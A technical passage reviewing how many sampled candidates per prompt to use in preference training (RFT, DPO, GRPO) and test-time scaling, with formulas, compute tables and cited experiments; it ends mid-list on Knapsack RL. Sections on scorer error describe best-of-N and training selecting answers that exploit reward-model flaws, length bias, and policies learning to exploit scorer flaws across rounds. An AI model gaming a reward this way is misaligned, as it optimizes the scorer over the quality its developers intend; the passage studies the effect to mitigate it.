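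RFT trains the policy directly toward this target when it imitates the highest-scoring candidate. DPO can overshoot the target or fall short, depending on β and the length of training. In practice, training captures only part of the gain. If it captured all of it, several small rounds would need far fewer candidates than one large round. After a perfect round at N = 8, the best of eight new candidates would be as good as the best of 64 from the starting policy, using only 16 candidates per prompt across both rounds.

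With a checker, imitating all correct answers equally means multiplying the probability of each by 1/p, where p is the probability that a sampled answer is correct. The KL divergence from the original policy is then ln(1/p), which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 4.6 at p = 0.01. The harder problem therefore needs both more candidates and a much larger change to the policy.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that best-of-N beats a single draw from the same policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time when the scorer that selects the best candidate is also used to compare them. This limit is 80% at N = 4, 89% at N = 8 and 97% at N = 32.

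### Repeated sampling at test time

Most of the evidence on large N comes from test-time scaling, spending more compute on answering a question without changing the model. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with automatic tests, coverage (the share of problems that at least one sample solves) rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Coverage was much less useful when no checker was available to pick the answer. On competition mathematics, going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the coverage of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 82.9% to 98.44%, while choosing one answer by majority vote or with a reward model improved accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41% at best.

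Brown and colleagues also compared model sizes at equal FLOPs. The 8-billion-parameter model always had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter model from the same family on three sets of mathematics problems, but the larger model was almost always better on competitive programming.

Later studies compare repeated sampling with other uses of the same compute. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) counted every generated token for seven methods, including self-criticism, debate between copies of a model and having the model pick its best answer. The baseline was to sample repeatedly, using the same number of tokens, and take the most common answer. In 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than the baseline and ten were reliably worse. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the 150 questions per test were too few to reliably detect differences of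 less than about five points.

In Mirzaei's baseline, drawing 16 samples instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 44.1% to 55.8%, and the largest model's from 67.9% to 74.4%. On grade-school problems, the largest model gained 3.3 points from a starting accuracy of 90.1%. In every case, the number of tokens generated rose about sixteenfold.

The SELF-POT benchmark covers newer models and more kinds of task. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five low-cost models on 350 tasks and counted every call against the budget, including calls to a judge. Only two of the seven earlier studies with judge calls in its survey had counted those calls. Drawing three candidates and asking the same model to choose raised mathematics accuracy by 4.0 points on average (95% interval 0.3 to 7.7).

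In programming, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, even though the pools contained a correct program in 457 of 500 cases. The judge often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases changed the result to a gain of 3.6 points. Choosing the program that passed the most public examples gave a gain of 6.8 points, with 453 correct submissions, and used less compute because it needed no judge.

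Sampling more candidates did not always beat using a better model. The strongest of the five low-cost models, with three candidates per problem and a judge, solved 52 of 60 mathematics problems at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one answer per problem, at $0.103 per problem.

There is less evidence for tasks without checkable answers. For machine translation, *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) compared independent samples with sequential ones, where the model sees its earlier attempts. Sequential sampling explored the possible translations more effectively on a small budget, but on larger budgets it could be less accurate than independent sampling. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that no single strategy is best across models and prompts.

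### What carries over to training data

The order statistics and the coverage formula apply directly to training pipelines, because they describe the pool of candidates and don't depend on how the best one is used. Brown and colleagues' coverage results therefore apply to collecting correct solutions for RFT, where the pipeline has a checker or reference answers for its training problems. Their finding that majority voting levels off with more samples matters less there, because the pipeline doesn't have to guess which answer is right. It matters more if a team trains on problems without reference answers and uses the most common answer as the label.

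Sampling many candidates for a hard problem is much harder to justify in training than at test time. At test time, a user wants the answer to one particular question, so a hundred attempts may be worthwhile. A training problem is useful only for what the policy learns from it about other problems, and a team can skip it. At p = 0.01, a hundred candidates contain one correct solution on average. The same number would allow eight candidates for each of a dozen problems at p = 0.5, and nearly all of those problems would yield both right and wrong answers. The policy may still learn more from each solution to a hard problem, but coverage curves don't measure this.

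Results about mixing models apply only partly to preference pipelines. In *Scaling LLM Inference Efficiently with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) learned how to divide samples among models, temperatures and other settings. The mixture beat the best single setting with 128 times less compute on code generation and 25 times less on four reasoning tasks. A mixture can help this much partly because a problem with p near zero under one setting may be easy under another. But candidates from another model are not on-policy, so a solution that takes little compute to find may be less useful for training.

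Finally, p is fixed at test time, whereas training changes it between rounds. It usually rises, so problems that once needed many samples become easy and then stop producing wrong answers, but it can also fall. *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often narrow a model to a few strategies, so that on some prompts success becomes too rare to find with a practical number of samples.

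## Why can more candidates fail to improve the trained model?

Adding candidates never lowers the best score in the pool, but training on the larger pool can still produce a worse model. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. Its length-controlled win rate was 45.2% with 5 candidates per prompt, 46.9% with 20 and 42.0% with 400.

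Two different problems can cause such a decline, and fixing one may not help with the other. The first is that the scorer overrates some answers, and sampling more candidates turns up more of them. The second is that the lowest-scoring of several hundred candidates can be a bad choice for the rejected answer in a DPO pair, even if its score is accurate.

### A wide search finds the scorer's mistakes

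Some kinds of scorer error waste compute, but extra candidates still help on average. Suppose a score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If scores and quality have a correlation of 0.6, best-of-N gets 60% of the improvement that a perfect scorer would give. With 64 candidates, that is 1.40 standard deviations of quality instead of 2.34.

Adding candidates can make the trained model worse only if the reward model's errors are concentrated among rare, high-scoring answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the top score despite being worthless. A pool of 8 candidates contains such an answer less than 1% of the time, a pool of 64 about 6%, and a pool of 512 about 40%. Best-of-N selects it whenever it is present. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would barely reveal the flaw.

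Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the decline in a controlled experiment, which Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarize in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and optimized the policy against a different, imperfect reward model. As the policy's KL divergence from its starting point grew, the gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of the divergence, the same shape as the theoretical limit in the last section, and then fell. Later work found a similar rise and fall in DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

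Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data behind the reward model. If it learned from M comparisons, they prove in a simplified setting that the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the limit on KL divergence, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise this bound. For best-of-N, K is roughly ln N, so the useful number of candidates grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. In the paper's experiments, the peak gain closely followed √(ln M) as M rose from 600 to 300,000, a range over which √(ln M) grows by only 40%.

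Newer models show the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applied best-of-N to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a small reward model. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On varied reasoning problems far from that domain, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

These results come from selecting answers without training on them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in training, using online DPO on models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Some policies trained with a weak reward model as the judge won more than 90% of comparisons scored by that same model, while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10%.

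### How many candidates can a flawed scorer support?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze this question for a single prompt. They compare the average true reward of best-of-N's answers with that of a better target policy, and call the difference regret. Their bound on it depends on two quantities:

- ε² is the average squared difference between the reward model's score and the true reward, measured on answers that the sampling policy ordinarily writes.
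- C, the coverage coefficient, describes how hard the target's answers are to find. For each answer, divide its probability under the target by its probability under the sampling policy, then average over the answers the target writes. If the target makes each of its answers ten times as probable as before, C is 10.

Let R be the largest possible reward. If N is at least a constant times C × ln(R/ε), the regret is at most of the order of

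R × C × ln(R/ε) / N + √(N ε²)

The first term covers the risk that the pool contains no answer as good as the target's, a risk that falls as N grows. The second covers the scorer's mistakes. Best-of-N raises any answer's probability by at most a factor of N, so the average squared error among selected answers can be up to N times its ordinary value, ε². Taking the square root gives √(N ε²).

The one-in-a-thousand flaw gives ε² = 0.001 if rewards run from 0 to 1. The table uses this value with C = 10 and omits the constants and the logarithm, so only the shape of the trend is meaningful.

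| Candidates (N) | Good answers missed | Scorer error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 128 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 512 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The sum is smallest at about 74 candidates. In general, ignoring the logarithm, the best N scales as (C/ε)^(2/3) and the regret at that N scales as (C ε²)^(1/3). Halving ε therefore raises the best N by only about 59% and cuts the regret by 37%.

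Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems the regret does grow as √(N ε²), up to logarithmic factors, so large N can do harm. The upper bound alone wouldn't show this, because it might be loose. They also prove that for every N there is a problem on which best-of-N has regret of at least order ε^(2/3). The lower bound for any method is of order √(C ε²), which shrinks faster than ε^(2/3) as the scorer improves, so best-of-N can't match it in general, even with a perfectly tuned N.

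It comes close when the target raises no single answer's probability by much more than the average. Right-or-wrong tasks meet this condition because equal imitation of all correct answers raises each one's probability by the same factor. The first term then falls exponentially as N grows. In the example, the best N drops to about 37 and the sum to about 0.22.

### Selecting less greedily

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, doesn't always take the top-scoring answer. It aims to sample from

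π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (score(y) − λ) / β)

where λ is a cutoff chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Answers that score below the cutoff are never selected. Above it, an answer's weight rises in a straight line with its score, so a freak score can't crowd out everything else. In practice, the method draws N candidates, estimates λ from their scores, then goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance.

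The parameter β limits how much the method can raise any answer's probability, whereas in best-of-N that limit is set by N. With β = √(ε²/C), the regret is on the order of √(C ε²), which matches the floor up to a constant. In the example, that is 0.10, compared with 0.41 for best-of-N. The method needs roughly R/β candidates, or about 100 here before logarithmic factors, and adding more doesn't weaken the guarantee. But choosing this β requires knowing ε and C, so in practice a team has to tune it.

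The experiments used up to 8,192 candidates per problem. With the weakest of four reward models and Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the policy, best-of-N lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% relative to no selection, while the alternative raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N gained 13.1% and the alternative 12.4%, a difference within the margin of error. The comparison favored the alternative because Huang and colleagues tuned its β parameter but kept N at its maximum for best-of-N.

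Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike. They instead train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtract its prediction error from each answer's score. Answers unlike those it trained on get a larger deduction. On grade-school mathematics, this raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the varied reasoning problems, selecting on the combined score reached 11.0%, while selecting on the deduction alone reached 22.1%. Since selection on these problems worked better without the reward model's score, they are not a strong test of methods meant to make good use of a reward model.

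Both methods address scorer error, and both teams evaluated them at test time. The analysis should also apply to RFT, which imitates the selected answer, and to the chosen answer in DPO. Training also adds a risk, because a policy that learns to exploit a flaw in the scorer will do so more often in the next round.

A penalty on KL divergence gives limited protection, because best-of-512 has a KL divergence of at most 5.2 yet selects a worthless answer 40% of the time in the example. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, study a related failure in learning from noisy preference labels. A bad answer that appears only once may be marked as preferred by chance, or a good one as rejected. They construct problems with three possible answers in which DPO and several variants have at least a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. In another construction,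 the starting policy is already the best available and training makes it worse. Their method gives more weight to well-covered answers and gradually adjusts labels that the data don't support. It beat DPO by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval.

### Longer answers

The best-known flaw in reward models is a preference for longer responses. If length and score are roughly normal with a correlation of 0.3, the higher-scoring of two candidates is on average 0.34 standard deviations longer than the other, while the best of 64 is 1.4 standard deviations longer than the worst. Sampling more candidates can therefore turn a mild bias in the scorer into a conspicuous length difference in the training pairs.

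Repeated rounds can have the same effect even when N is small. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for three rounds. The first round used existing answers, and the other two sampled two answers per prompt. By the third round, the model's answers were about 2.7 times as long as those of the baseline model, GPT-4 Preview. Its win rate was 57.6% before controlling for length and 45.5% after. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries, the model scored 18.1%, compared with 22.1% after a single round of DPO.

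Their remedy adds a length term to the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β × preference margin + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

The preference margin is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss. When the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, the new term already lowers the loss, so the pair has less influence on the update. With α = 0.02, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 if its chosen answer is 50 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 50 tokens shorter, instead of 0.5 in both cases. With the term, answers stayed about as long as the baseline's, and the length-controlled win rate reached 50.5%.

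Even with the length term, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 72.0% before training to 65.8% after the third round. Correcting the scorer's length bias does not fix its other errors.

Developers often filter the pairs instead. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese language models, describes dropping any pair in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Ettinger and colleagues also control length in DPO.

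### Choosing the rejected answer

The second problem is specific to methods that train on pairs. RFT doesn't use rejected answers, and GRPO trains on all the candidates unless a team keeps only a subset with widely spread rewards. When a checker only labels answers right or wrong, all the wrong answers score the same, so there is no lowest-scoring one to pick.

Xiao and colleagues studied the problem with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: the developers' instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, and a version of each that they fine-tuned themselves on public conversations. For each prompt in UltraFeedback, a public set of instructions, they sampled 5 to 200 candidate answers and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. They then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and trained on these pairs for one epoch. The most complete results are for the instruction-tuned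 Llama model, which they also trained with 400 candidates per prompt.

| Candidates per prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.8% |
| 2 | 31.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% |
| 20 | 46.9% |
| 60 | 43.0% |
| 200 | 43.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% |

Five candidates were enough for most of the gain. The instruction-tuned Mistral model also improved slightly before declining, while the fine-tuned Llama model's results fluctuated without consistently improving.

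To find out which pairs work better, Xiao and colleagues calculated the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of each prompt's scores. They then picked seven answers: the lowest, the highest, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These make 21 possible pairs, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always the chosen one. They trained each of the four models on each kind of pair, which gave 84 trained models.

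The best pair was usually μ + 2σ against μ − 2σ. It gave the instruction-tuned Llama model a win rate of 48.18%, about three points more than the conventional rule with five candidates. Pairs whose two scores were similar did badly, and μ + 2σ against μ + σ reached only 34.63%. No kind of pair left a model worse than it was before training.

The experiment with 400 candidates shows most clearly what matters.

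| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | not applicable |

In the middle column, the chosen answers are the same in every row. Replacing the lowest-scoring answer with one near μ − 2σ raises the win rate by seven points, so overrated chosen answers can't explain that part of the decline.

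But the evidence for placing the rejected answer specifically two standard deviations below the mean is weak. When the chosen answer is the highest-scoring one, AlpacaEval win rates differ by less than one point for rejected answers anywhere between μ − 2σ and the mean, and a win rate near 50% can have a standard error of up to 1.8 points. The data do clearly support avoiding the extreme, though. The lowest of 400 normally distributed scores lies about three standard deviations below the mean, and a rejected answer that low reduces the win rate much more than one at the mean.

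### Why the lowest-scoring answer teaches so little

Xiao and colleagues attribute this failure to overfitting, meaning that the policy learns peculiarities of the training pairs that don't carry over to new prompts. They recorded the training loss for six kinds of pair, all with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one. Pairing it with the lowest-scoring answer gave the smallest loss but not the best win rate. Pairing it with an answer scoring about μ + 2σ left the loss almost flat, which suggests that the policy could hardly distinguish the two answers. With highest-against-lowest pairs, the loss also fell as N rose from 5 to 400, while the win rate rose slightly and then fell.

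One theoretical argument is that the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens as the number of candidates, N, grows, and at large gaps the logistic function in the loss flattens out, leaving little to learn from. As stated, this doesn't quite apply to DPO, whose loss doesn't use the reward model's scores. The argument works better if the gap measures how easily the policy can separate the two answers. When the rejected answer is obviously defective, a few updates may push its probability down. The loss then becomes small, and the pair stops contributing before the policy has learned much about what makes a good answer better than an average one.

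That explanation fits the loss curves as well as overfitting does. Measuring the loss on held-out pairs would help distinguish them, since overfitting should make it rise while the training loss falls. Reward model errors may also contribute. Searching many candidates for the lowest score finds answers that the reward model underrates, just as searching for the highest finds those it overrates, and training then teaches the policy to avoid some good answers.

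### Best of N against worst of five

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues propose using the highest-scoring of all N candidates as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring of five picked at random as the rejected answer. Extra candidates then improve the chosen answer without making the rejected one more extreme.

With this rule, win rates in conversation rose for all four models as N increased from 5 to 200, although the gains sometimes slowed and the instruction-tuned Llama model's win rate fell slightly between 100 and 200. When a different reward model, Skywork, was used, the Llama model improved and then leveled off. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics barely changed, from 76.9% with 5 candidates to 77.3% with 200.

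For normally distributed scores, the worst of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls below μ − 2σ just 11% of the time. That makes it a poor approximation of μ − 2σ, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as an effective proxy. It would take the worst of about 28 to average two standard deviations below the mean. Choosing the worst of five can still work because it avoids extreme answers, and the exact position between μ − 2σ and the mean matters little.

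The size of the gain is less certain. Xiao and colleagues report a win rate of 49.1% with 400 candidates, against 45.2% for their own conventional run with five. The 49.1% matches their result for pairing the highest-scoring candidate with one at μ − 2σ, so it may not come from the worst-of-five rule. They also quote a published DPO result of 48.2% for the same model with five candidates, which would reduce the gain to about one point. Going from 5 candidates to 400 takes about 45 times as much arithmetic, according to the compute formula for DPO with a reward model the same size as the policy.

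This remedy addresses only pair choice. The chosen answer is still the highest-scoring one in the whole pool, so its exposure to scorer error grows with N, which might explain the slight drop between 100 and 200 candidates. Choosing an answer near μ + 2σ instead would limit that exposure. Doing so made almost no difference with 200 candidates (48.2% against 48.1%) and added 1.6 points with 400, as long as the rejected answer was near μ − 2σ. Scorer error therefore seems to have had little effect in these experiments, as measured by AlpacaEval. If AlpacaEval's judge shares some of the reward model's preferences, it will miss some of the same mistakes.

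### Does the finding hold elsewhere?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) come closest to a contrary result in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They ranked five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt by reward-model score and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairs. When the best answer was chosen, the win rate was 36.5% with the worst answer rejected and 33.6% with the second-best rejected. When the worst answer was always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer improved from second-worst to best. The quality of the chosen answer mattered far more than that of the rejected one, and the lowest-scoring answer worked best as the rejected one.

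The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The worst of five answers is a fairly ordinary bad answer, and the conventional rule also worked well with five candidates in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. The decline appeared somewhere above 20 candidates, a range Pan and colleagues didn't test. Pan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Khaki and colleagues, who found that pairing the best answer with the worst or with a random one gave similar results. That agrees with the nearly flat range between μ − 2σ and the mean.

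The studies do differ on pairs with similar scores, which lowered results by only three points in Pan and colleagues' experiment but by twenty or more in some of Xiao and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Pan and colleagues used answers from a mixture of other models, so their policy could improve just by imitating the chosen ones. In a separate test, imitation alone reached 35.8%, compared with 37.6% for a version of online DPO with the same chosen answers. A policy that learns from its own samples has less to gain from imitation and depends more on the contrast within each pair.

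Oh and colleagues tested a more elaborate selection method, which uses the policy's probabilities to find the most informative prompts and pairs. It gave no consistent advantage over random pairs and made each cycle about 20 times slower. It clearly helped only with a 2-billion-parameter model, which sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs. This is further evidence that precise pair selection adds little once a pipeline avoids harmful pairs, although the study didn't test the μ − 2σ rule.

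No one appears to have directly replicated the 21-pair comparison on newer or larger models. Pairing the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest-scoring one is still in use, with filters. For helpfulness, the LLM-jp-4 team forms such a pair only if the highest score is above 6 out of 10 and the two scores differ by at least 2 points. These filters remove pairs with too little contrast, but not those with too much.

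## How many candidates should each prompt get?

In most experiments that vary the number of candidates per prompt during training, four to eight candidates give most of the gain. Few of these experiments hold total compute fixed, so part of the benefit of more candidates may come from the extra compute.

### Reinforcement learning with larger groups

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter chat model with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 candidates per prompt. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that usually trains a second network to predict rewards and limits how far each update can move the policy. They scored every candidate with a reward model and used all of them in the update.

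Accuracy in mathematics, science and coding mostly rose with the number of candidates per prompt. The largest gains usually came between one and four candidates, and the improvement slowed between 8 and 16. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, followed no consistent trend. On AlignBench, which the team used to measure the quality of open-ended answers, performance dropped significantly at 16 candidates.

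Hou and colleagues also compared PPO with GRPO at two values of N. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks. The model averaged 50.7 on these benchmarks before reinforcement learning.

| Method | Reward model | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| GRPO | 9B | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| PPO | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

Quadrupling the number of candidates per prompt (N) added between 0.1 and 1.1 points. The return on compute is even lower than the flattening curve suggests, because each update used 128 prompts regardless of N. The runs with 16 candidates therefore generated, scored and trained on four times as much text as the runs with four. The larger batch also confounds the comparison. Hou and colleagues saw training rewards rise faster at larger N but could not tell whether the cause was the larger batch or a better estimate of each prompt's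 average reward.

The result for a single candidate also needs caution, because the team rescaled each reward by subtracting the mean for that prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. With one candidate, this gives zero divided by zero, so that run presumably used another rule. Going from one candidate to two may therefore have changed the method as well as N.

Using the same reward models to pick the best of N answers, without any training, raised the average over four reasoning benchmarks far more than using them to train the policy did. A best-of-N curve is therefore a poor predictor of the gains from training with N candidates.

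With a checker instead of a reward model, accuracy seems to keep improving up to a larger N. In *Reinforce-Ada*, Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO. Average accuracy was 45.3% with four candidates per prompt, 46.1% with eight and 47.3% with 16, with no sign of leveling off. In *Knapsack RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect for the 7-billion-parameter model of the same family, whose average rose from 39.8 with four candidates to 45.2 with eight. Both studies kept the number of prompts per update fixed, so here too, doubling N doubled the compute.

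A plausible reason for the difference is that a reward model gives some signal even for two mediocre answers, whereas a checker gives none until the group contains both a right answer and a wrong one. Extra candidates also expose a checker's blind spots less easily than a reward model's.

### Preference training with one to seven samples

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, varied the number of samples in Direct Nash Optimization, a form of iterative DPO. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers and GPT-4o writes one more. GPT-4o then rates all of them from 0 to 6. Every answer rated 5 or higher forms a pair with every answer rated at least two points lower, so one prompt can yield many pairs. (A one-point gap is enough when the policy's answer beats GPT-4o's.) The team ran three rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model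 in 2024, with these results:

| Samples from the policy | Length-controlled win rate | Pairs selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.9% | 6,733 |
| 3 | 46.0% | 28,346 |
| 5 | 43.9% | 68,524 |
| 7 | 44.2% | 68,819 |

Every setting improved greatly on the untrained model's 31.7% win rate, but the four results lie within 2.1 points of each other and show no trend. Each comes from a single run. A separate five-sample run in a different configuration reached 45.3%, 1.4 points above the five-sample result in the table, so most of the spread could be noise.

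The rows differ in the amount of training as well as the number of samples. Each round makes one pass over its pairs, so the model with five samples received about ten times as many updates as the model with one, but it did no better. The single-sample setting also needed only a fifth of the generation, so it looks like the best use of compute.

A second experiment by Tsai and colleagues also suggests that the number of pairs matters little here. When they raised the minimum rating gap from one point to five, the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, but win rates stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

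These results may not carry over to pipelines without a stronger model's answer in the pool. With GPT-4o's answer included, even the single-sample setting has two candidates to compare, one of them from a stronger model. Removing that answer from the five-sample setting lowered the win rate by 6.9 points, over three times the spread in win rates across the four sample counts. GPT-4o also judged the evaluation, so some of that drop may reflect a bias toward its own style.

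The pairing rule greatly affects the compute budget. With five samples per prompt, each round took three to four hours of generation and six to eight hours of training on the same four GPUs. If the team had kept one pair per prompt, training would have been much shorter, and generation would probably have taken longer than training.

Common defaults fall within the range these experiments support. Tsai and colleagues used five samples in their main runs, and Hou and colleagues recommend four or eight. Li and colleagues give eight as a typical number for reinforcement learning, while Xiong and colleagues cite 16 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Drawing more can be worthwhile for RFT because it keeps only correct answers. Yuan and colleagues drew 100 per problem.

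### More candidates or more prompts

A team that lowers N can use the compute it saves on more prompts. For DPO with one pair per prompt, one epoch and a reward model the size of the policy, each prompt takes (4N + 16)WL FLOPs. The table shows how many prompts a team could process at other values of N with the compute needed for 10,000 prompts at N = 8. It also repeats the earlier figures for the expected gap between best and worst scores, in standard deviations, assuming normally distributed scores.

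| Candidates (N) | Prompts | Expected gap | Prompts × gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 1.13 | 22,600 |
| 4 | 15,000 | 2.06 | 30,900 |
| 5 | 13,333 | 2.33 | 31,000 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 2.85 | 28,500 |
| 16 | 6,000 | 3.53 | 21,200 |
| 32 | 3,333 | 4.14 | 13,800 |

The last column is a crude measure of the total contrast in the training data, and it peaks at five candidates. If a FLOP takes 5.6 times as long in generation as in training, as estimated earlier for an H100, the peak moves to three. The measure assumes that a pair's usefulness is proportional to its gap and that the last prompt is as useful as the first. Neither assumption is quite right. For example, the gap in a pair can be too large as well as too small. But the errors would have to be large to justify 32 candidates per prompt.

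GRPO trains on every candidate, so a fixed budget covers the same number of candidates however a team groups them. Small groups have a disadvantage, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, which is only an estimate of the true average and includes the candidate's own reward. Without the division by the standard deviation, the expected update from a group of N candidates is (N − 1)/N of what it would be with the true average. If rewards are also roughly unrelated to the size of each candidate's gradient, the group provides about as much information as N − 1 candidates whose rewards are compared with the true average.

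The useful share is then 50% for N = 2, 75% for N = 4, 88% for N = 8 and 94% for N = 16. Moving from N = 8 to N = 16 gains about 7% per candidate but halves the number of prompts.

This mostly holds for hard problems too. If the policy solves each problem once in a hundred attempts, 800 candidates contain eight correct answers on average, whether they come from 100 problems or 50. Sampling more candidates per problem leaves fewer groups without a correct answer, but it doesn't produce more correct answers in total. The case for a larger N is stronger when good prompts are scarce, though a team can also return to the same prompts in a later epoch and sample from a better policy.

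There is little direct evidence. Hou and colleagues compared adding questions with adding answers per question, but only in training data for a reward model, using up to 11,000 mathematics questions with 5 to 40 solutions each. For the same amount of data, more questions always worked better. That result may not hold for training a policy. When they trained a policy with more than 200,000 prompts available, benchmark scores rose quickly and then flattened while the reward kept climbing. Extra prompts therefore also have diminishing returns, at least with a learned reward model.

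### Pairs that need no search

Delta learning avoids the choice of N by using two answers per prompt, one from a strong model as the chosen answer and one from a weak model as the rejected answer. Neither answer needs to be scored, because the label comes from the known difference between the models. Ettinger and colleagues used this approach for the preference data of Olmo 3 and report that it improved the model's reasoning beyond what imitation alone had achieved.

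If the strong model has S parameters and the weak one has U, generating a pair takes 2(S + U)L FLOPs. Sampling and scoring N candidates takes 4WLN when the reward model is the size of the policy, so the two cost the same at

N = (S + U) / 2W

For an 8-billion-parameter policy, generating a pair with a strong model of 32 billion parameters and a weak one of 1 billion takes about as much compute as a search over two candidates, the smallest search possible. A team can also generate the pairs once and reuse them for several policies. Because this method uses no scorer, it doesn't select for answers that a scorer overrates.

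Labeling answers by which model wrote them can mislabel pairs, because the stronger model doesn't always write the better answer. Tsai and colleagues tested a related rule that always treats GPT-4o's answer as chosen and the policy's answers as rejected. This rule gave a length-controlled win rate of 35.2%, compared with 43.9% when they used ratings to pick the chosen and rejected answers. In the third round of their main run, the policy's answer beat GPT-4o's in 7,602 pairs and lost in 6,057, although the one-point threshold for the policy's wins inflates the first number.

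Delta learning is less exposed to this problem if the weak model stays far behind the strong one, but a policy in training doesn't stay that far behind. The size of the penalty is also uncertain. The two rules had almost the same win rate before the length correction (42.0% and 41.8%), so the difference depends on a correction that Tsai and colleagues hadn't validated for answers as long as theirs.

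Neither answer in a delta-learning pair comes from the policy, so the data are off-policy. The rejected answer may contain mistakes that the policy would never make, and training against those mistakes teaches the policy little.

### Why equal numbers waste candidates

All the experiments so far gave every prompt the same number of candidates, but success rates vary widely between prompts. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 18,000 mathematics problems, with eight candidates each, and tracked the share of candidates that contributed to each update. That share never exceeded 60%. At the start, nearly all groups of eight were entirely wrong. By the thousandth update, about 40% of groups were entirely right, and the share of candidates that contributed had fallen to about 20%.

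For a problem with success rate p, the expected number of candidates until both a right and a wrong answer have appeared is

1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

A preference pair built from correctness labels needs one correct and one incorrect candidate. If each candidate is independently correct with probability p, getting both takes an average of 3 candidates at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.01. A 90% chance of getting both at p = 0.01 takes about 230 candidates.

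Adaptive allocation keeps the total number of candidates fixed and shifts them to the prompts where they should help most. The methods differ in how they estimate p and how they measure the benefit of extra candidates.

### Knapsack RL step by step

Li and colleagues treat allocation as a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. Here the capacity is the total number of candidates, 2,048 for a batch of 256 prompts, and an item is a prompt combined with a number of candidates. The method works as follows:

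1. In the first epoch, every prompt gets eight candidates. After that, the share of correct answers in the previous epoch serves as the estimate of p.
2. For each prompt and each possible N, the method calculates a value, (1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N) × p(1 − p)².
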